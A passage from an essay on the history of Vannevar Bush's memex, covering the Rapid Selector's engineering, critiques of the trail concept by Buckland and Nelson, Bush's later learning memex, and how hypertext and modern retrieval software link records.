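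Yale University solved the copying problem in the early 1950s with a lamp that stayed on and a copy film that moved at the same speed as the original. Yale never finished its machine, and the Bureau of Standards took over the equipment. Bagg and Greenwald ran it at five feet a second and struggled with dirt. The film built up static electricity as it unwound, which attracted dust, and the photocells could register a speck as a code. Bagg and Greenwald cleaned the film with brushes and a radioactive source that removed the charge.

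By 1961 the Navy's Bureau of Ships had a Rapid Selector in regular use, with an initial collection of 1,200 documents. Staff made about 150 searches a month, each taking about twelve minutes, and indexing a document took twenty minutes. The machine was useful in an office, but it came more than twenty years after Bush's proposal and covered far less material than a private library. LaHood saw no appreciable effect on libraries from any of these selectors.

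### Verdicts on the design

*The other Memex* (Burke, 2014) calls both of Bush's pre-war machines "less than successful". A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Bush's rapid selector* quotes Burke's view that the selector was the closest Bush came to building a memex, though it was neither desk-sized nor affordable. It also lacked the memex's most important feature, because it could find pages but not join them.

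Buckland thinks that the memex's features were "more or less feasible individually" in 1939, but that combining them in one workstation would probably not have been practical. He is right that the screens, the keyboard and a film library of moderate size were feasible. He seems to overrate the feasibility of the links and the handwritten notes, because the machines of the 1950s still could not add marks to finished film.

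Bush acknowledged these problems in the 1945 essay, writing that "technical difficulties of all sorts have been ignored", but added that he had also ignored inventions that might arrive at any time. In his memoir *Pieces of the Action* (1970), he wrote that no memex could have been built when the essay appeared. That is true of the desk he described, but engineers in 1945 might have managed a larger, slower machine that held a few thousand books on film, kept its links on punched cards and took a minute or so to add a page. It would have cost far more than most individuals could afford, and its owner could not have written in the margins.

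## Who makes the links: the person and the machine, 1945 to 2026

### What Bush gave to machines in 1945

In the 1945 design, the owner decides which pages belong together, and the desk stores that decision and carries it out. This follows from a division of work that Bush described earlier in the essay. "For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," he wrote, but he considered creative and repetitive thought very different, and he thought machines could do much of the repetitive kind.

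Bush's simplest example was adding a column of figures. Engineers had already built devices that read typed digits with photocells and pressed the keys, so even that part didn't need a person. He then extended the argument well beyond arithmetic. When someone combines facts by an established logical procedure, the creative part is choosing the facts and the procedure, and the rest is repetitive. A mathematician therefore needs a command of symbolic logic and an intuitive sense of which steps to try, but he doesn't have to be good with figures, or even at transforming equations by calculus. He should be able to leave that work to a machine, just as a driver leaves moving the car to the engine.

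Bush assigned formal logic to machines for the same reason. Relay circuits could draw one conclusion after another from a set of premises, with no more errors than an adding machine. Given "all bows made of horn are short" and "this bow is made of horn", such a device would conclude that this bow is short, but a person would still have to decide that horn bows were worth asking about.

Bush used the word "selection" for two different jobs. In his passage on logic, selecting the data is the creative part. In his passage on libraries, selection is what a punched-card machine does when a personnel officer wants a list of all employees who live in Trenton and know Spanish. In the memex, the two jobs are separate. The owner decides that an encyclopedia article and a page of a history belong together, and the machine can then jump between them. So when Bush wrote that selection by association might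 be mechanised, he was describing a machine that would repeat its owner's associations, not make new ones. He called the memex a supplement to memory and hoped it would give its owner "the privilege of forgetting" things that could be found again if needed.

### The version in *Life*

*Life*, however, reprinted Bush's essay with a subtitle about a possible future world in which man-made machines "will start to think". Buckland notes that *Time* summarised the essay under the heading "A Machine That Thinks", with a photograph of Bush captioned "Just turn the crank".

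The summary that *Life* printed below its subtitle was more careful, with separate entries for a "thinking machine" and the memex. The thinking machine was Bush's logic device, which would take premises and produce conclusions, and the memex was "an aid to memory". *Life* was therefore using "think" for work that Bush had classed as repetitive. Readers who saw only the subtitle could easily have expected the memex to do the thinking.

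At the end of the *Atlantic* essay, Bush asked whether a machine might one day pick up the nerve impulses in a typist's arm, or pass information to the brain without going through the eyes or fingers. He thought this too remote to predict, but he later returned to the idea of close connections between brain and machine.

### A memex that learns

Bush went on revising the memex for 25 years. Landow (1992), in *From Memex to Hypertext*, reviewed a collection of his writings on it that includes "Memex II", "Memex Revisited" (1967), a 1941 memorandum and a passage from his 1970 memoir. Landow and Barnet date "Memex II" to 1959, while Monoskop describes a manuscript draft dated August 1957. Bush may have worked on it for two years, but 1959 has better support, because Barnet quotes the text at length and Landow was reviewing the book that printed it.

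Microfilm mattered less in these versions. Bush turned to crystals in "Memex II" and, according to Nelson's *As We Will Think* (1972), to videotape in 1967. The larger change was in who made the trails.

In "Memex II" Bush described a mechanical mouse built by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had been a research assistant on Bush's selector. The mouse runs into the walls of a maze, turns and tries again until it gets through. Back at the entrance, it runs the maze without a mistake. Bush wanted a memex that would learn from experience like this. The 1967 memex kept a log of what its owner did, and Barnet describes how it would use his habits of association to extend his trails. After a period of observation, the owner could tell it to search for material and build a new trail, which it could do "even when the owner was not there". In the 1970 memoir, trails in heavy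 use "become emphasized", and Barnet adds that unused ones fade.

A library is harder for a machine to learn than a maze, because a wall stops the mouse at every wrong turn, while a memex that joins the wrong pages goes uncorrected unless the owner notices. Suppose the log shows that the owner went from a page on archery to a table of elastic constants eight times out of ten. The machine could reasonably join the two, but the log would look the same if he had gone back to the table eight times because he kept misreading it. His jump from the Turkish bow to people's resistance to innovation happened only once, in a conversation with a friend, so the machine would have had no earlier pattern to learn.

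Fading also reverses one of the main promises of the 1945 essay, that the owner's trails "do not fade". The later machine's trails would fade much as its owner's memories do. This would suit someone whose interests had moved on, since old trails would stop getting in his way, but it would be bad for a physician who sees a rare disease once in ten years and needs the trail he made last time.

### Brain and machine

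Bush thought the memex would influence its owner in turn. In "Memex II" he wrote that living and working with a memex "remolds the trails of the user's brain". As the owner repeatedly followed the same trails, his brain cells would form new connections that made better use of the machine's memory. Bush dropped this idea from the 1967 essay.

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and built an early hypertext system, told Barnet in a 1999 interview that Bush's idea of people and machines evolving together had inspired him. Monoskop lists no printing of "Memex II" before 1991. If that is right, Engelbart can hardly have taken the idea from that text, because he was already writing to Bush about his own plans in 1962. Barnet's bibliography describes it as "originally published 1959" but doesn't name where. The 1945 essay is a likelier source, because in it Bush wrote that anyone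 who wanted a machine to type what he dictated would have to alter his language to suit the machine, and that mechanisation might force such a change on scientists.

Bush still reserved artistic creation for people. In "Memex II" he wrote that machines are good at storing and recalling memories and at logical reasoning. A machine could help its user up to the point where he became an artist and made something beautiful out of ordinary thought. Bush wrote that this region "will always be barred to the machine". According to Landow, James Nyce and Paul Kahn, who edited the collection, argue that Bush drew back from equating mind and machine as a defence against materialism.

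Bush's line between creative work and work a machine can do is hard to apply to the memex. To build a new trail while its owner is away, the machine has to select items that belong together, which takes more than recall or deduction from premises. In 1945 Bush had counted choosing the data as creative. By 1967 he seems to have given part of that choice to the memex without saying that the line had moved. Computer programs have also crossed the line in mathematics, since they now find proofs as well as check them, and finding a proof includes choosing the steps.

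### Is a trail only an index term?

Buckland considers the memex "superficial and inherently self-defeating" because of its trails. A librarian indexes a document by its subject, while the memex owner codes it by its relevance to some theme, such as the superiority of the Turkish bow, and all the documents with that code form a trail. Buckland concludes that the code for a trail is in effect an index term, and that Bush had therefore brought back the indexing he wanted to replace.

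Buckland adds that it is a poor kind of index term. People's judgements of relevance are inconsistent, depend on the situation and change as people learn, whereas a document's subject stays much the same. One person's trails would therefore rarely satisfy anyone else. They would soon stop satisfying that person too, because, Buckland says, a pattern of trails would remain appropriate only as long as the user learned nothing, from the memex or in any other way.

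The claim about index terms is only partly right. The trail's name in a code space works like an index term, but the dots beside it lead to one particular item. If a librarian puts the term BOW on ten pages, a search for BOW returns them in no particular order. A trail joins those pages in a sequence that its owner chose for a reason, out of 1,814,400 possible sequences (counting a sequence and its reverse as one). The librarian could record an order by numbering the entries BOW 1, BOW 2 and so on, but the numbered entries would then be a trail.

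Buckland's point applies more strongly when the owner looks for a trail. He has to remember its name or read through his code book. This is easy with thirty trails, but with several thousand he would want the code book arranged by subject, and would again depend on the kind of classification that Bush complained about.

Stale trails are a problem for the 1945 machine because its joins are permanent. Buckland says that such a system could not change itself to follow its user's changing judgement. But the machine in Bush's 1967 book, which Buckland lists among his later writings on the memex, was meant to do this. It might not have worked, since frequent use is only a rough guide to relevance. An owner may follow a trail every week for years before he finds out that it rests on a mistake.

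### Trails as documents

Nelson, by contrast, thought Bush was proposing new kinds of document, which people would write, read, give away and publish. If a trail is a document, it matters little that it records what one person thought at one time, because a book does too. A review article from 1970 is out of date, but a reader can still learn from it which works its author connected and why.

Nelson distinguished casual rough notes from finished works with a structure that a reader can follow, and he counted the Turkish bow trail among the rough notes. Buckland's doubts about other users apply mainly to rough notes. A friend who receives forty pages on bows and elasticity, with an occasional handwritten comment, has to guess why one page follows another. For finished works, Nelson suggested a review article that would open directly into the works it discussed, with different notes for different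 kinds of reader. Somebody would have to write the explanations, which is most of the labour of writing an ordinary article.

In Xanadu, the system Nelson was developing, users also made the links themselves, between any two passages they liked. They could try out changes on alternative versions of a text and have the system log their actions so that they could undo them later. Nelson pointed out that the 1967 memex also kept a log. Bush wanted it so that the machine could learn from its owner, while Nelson wanted it so that people could change their minds, which deals with stale links more directly.

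Bush's hopes for inheritance depend on this dispute. In "Memex II" he asked whether a son could inherit his father's memex, "refined and polished over the years", and go on from there. He hoped this might produce leaders wise enough to save the world from its follies. If Buckland is right, the son would get links that suited what his father knew. Bush also had a more modest idea, which avoids some of this difficulty because no single person's trail has to suit everyone. He imagined a law library in which an attorney who found a reference would also find his colleagues' earlier comments and add his own. Bush realised that such a library would have to start among people with no conflict of interest, which rules out lawyers on opposite sides of a case.

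Robert Fairthorne, a British specialist in information retrieval, had already criticised the essay in the *Computer Journal* in 1958. Buckland quotes his remark about Bush that "few of his suggestions were original". Fairthorne also thought the essay timely and said it "opened people's eyes and purses". His remark about originality is fair for the microfilm machinery, most of which other inventors had described before 1945, but less fair for the trails. Paul Otlet had wanted each piece of information to keep its relationships with the others, but he did not describe a reader making his own named path and giving it to a friend.

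### From recorded paths to computed links

Around 1990, designers of hypertext systems returned to Bush's idea of the trail, and Landow's review describes several of their proposals. Randall Trigg argued that hypertext had adopted Bush's links but not his main idea, that people make links in the course of building a trail. A link in Bush's memex marks a step in a meaningful sequence, whereas in most hypertext it marks a relationship between two pages, and readers have to find their own way through.

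Norman Meyrowitz, who helped build the hypertext system Intermedia, proposed splitting the work between reader and computer. The computer would record everything readers opened, and they would then cut the steps they didn't want and keep the rest as a path. This removes most of the effort of making a trail, since readers no longer have to stop and tap a key to make each link. But the history includes every wrong turn, and readers have to edit it afterwards, when they may have forgotten why they opened a page.

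Tim Oren went furthest in giving the work of making links to the machine. He treated the 1967 memex as what programmers call an agent, software that acts for its user without step-by-step instructions. He stressed that trails could change while the owner was away, though computer users normally expect to find their files as they left them. An owner who came back to a changed trail would need to know which links he had made himself.

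All three could find support in Bush, because he had held different views at different times. Landow warns that readers of Bush tend to find their own ideas confirmed in him. He also cites a study by Linda Smith, who classified references to Bush in the technical literature and found that many who cited him showed little understanding of his proposal. The same caution applies to newer software whose makers call it a memex.

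In MyLifeBits, a Microsoft project of the 2000s, the computer engineer Gordon Bell tried out the storage side of the memex by keeping his papers, photographs, e-mail and the web pages he visited in digital form. Much of this material carries a date, so software can link items without the owner's help, for example by putting a photograph next to the calendar entry for the same afternoon. Such a link shows only that two things happened together, whereas a trail was meant to record a connection that someone had seen between them.

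Software can now also link records by meaning. In one common method, a program turns each passage in a person's files into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the person asks a question, the program does the same to the question, finds the passages whose lists are closest, and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Someone who asked for examples of people rejecting useful inventions could get back the page on the Europeans and the Turkish bow even if it contained none of the words in the question, whereas the man in Bush's story had to remember that he had a trail on the subject.

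The software does the linking here, and the person supplies the question and judges the answer. Because the program works out the connections afresh each time, they don't go stale the way Buckland described. But they leave no record of what the owner once thought belonged together, unless he or the program saves one. He can check the pages the model used, but it is much harder to notice a page the search missed, especially in files he has never read through.
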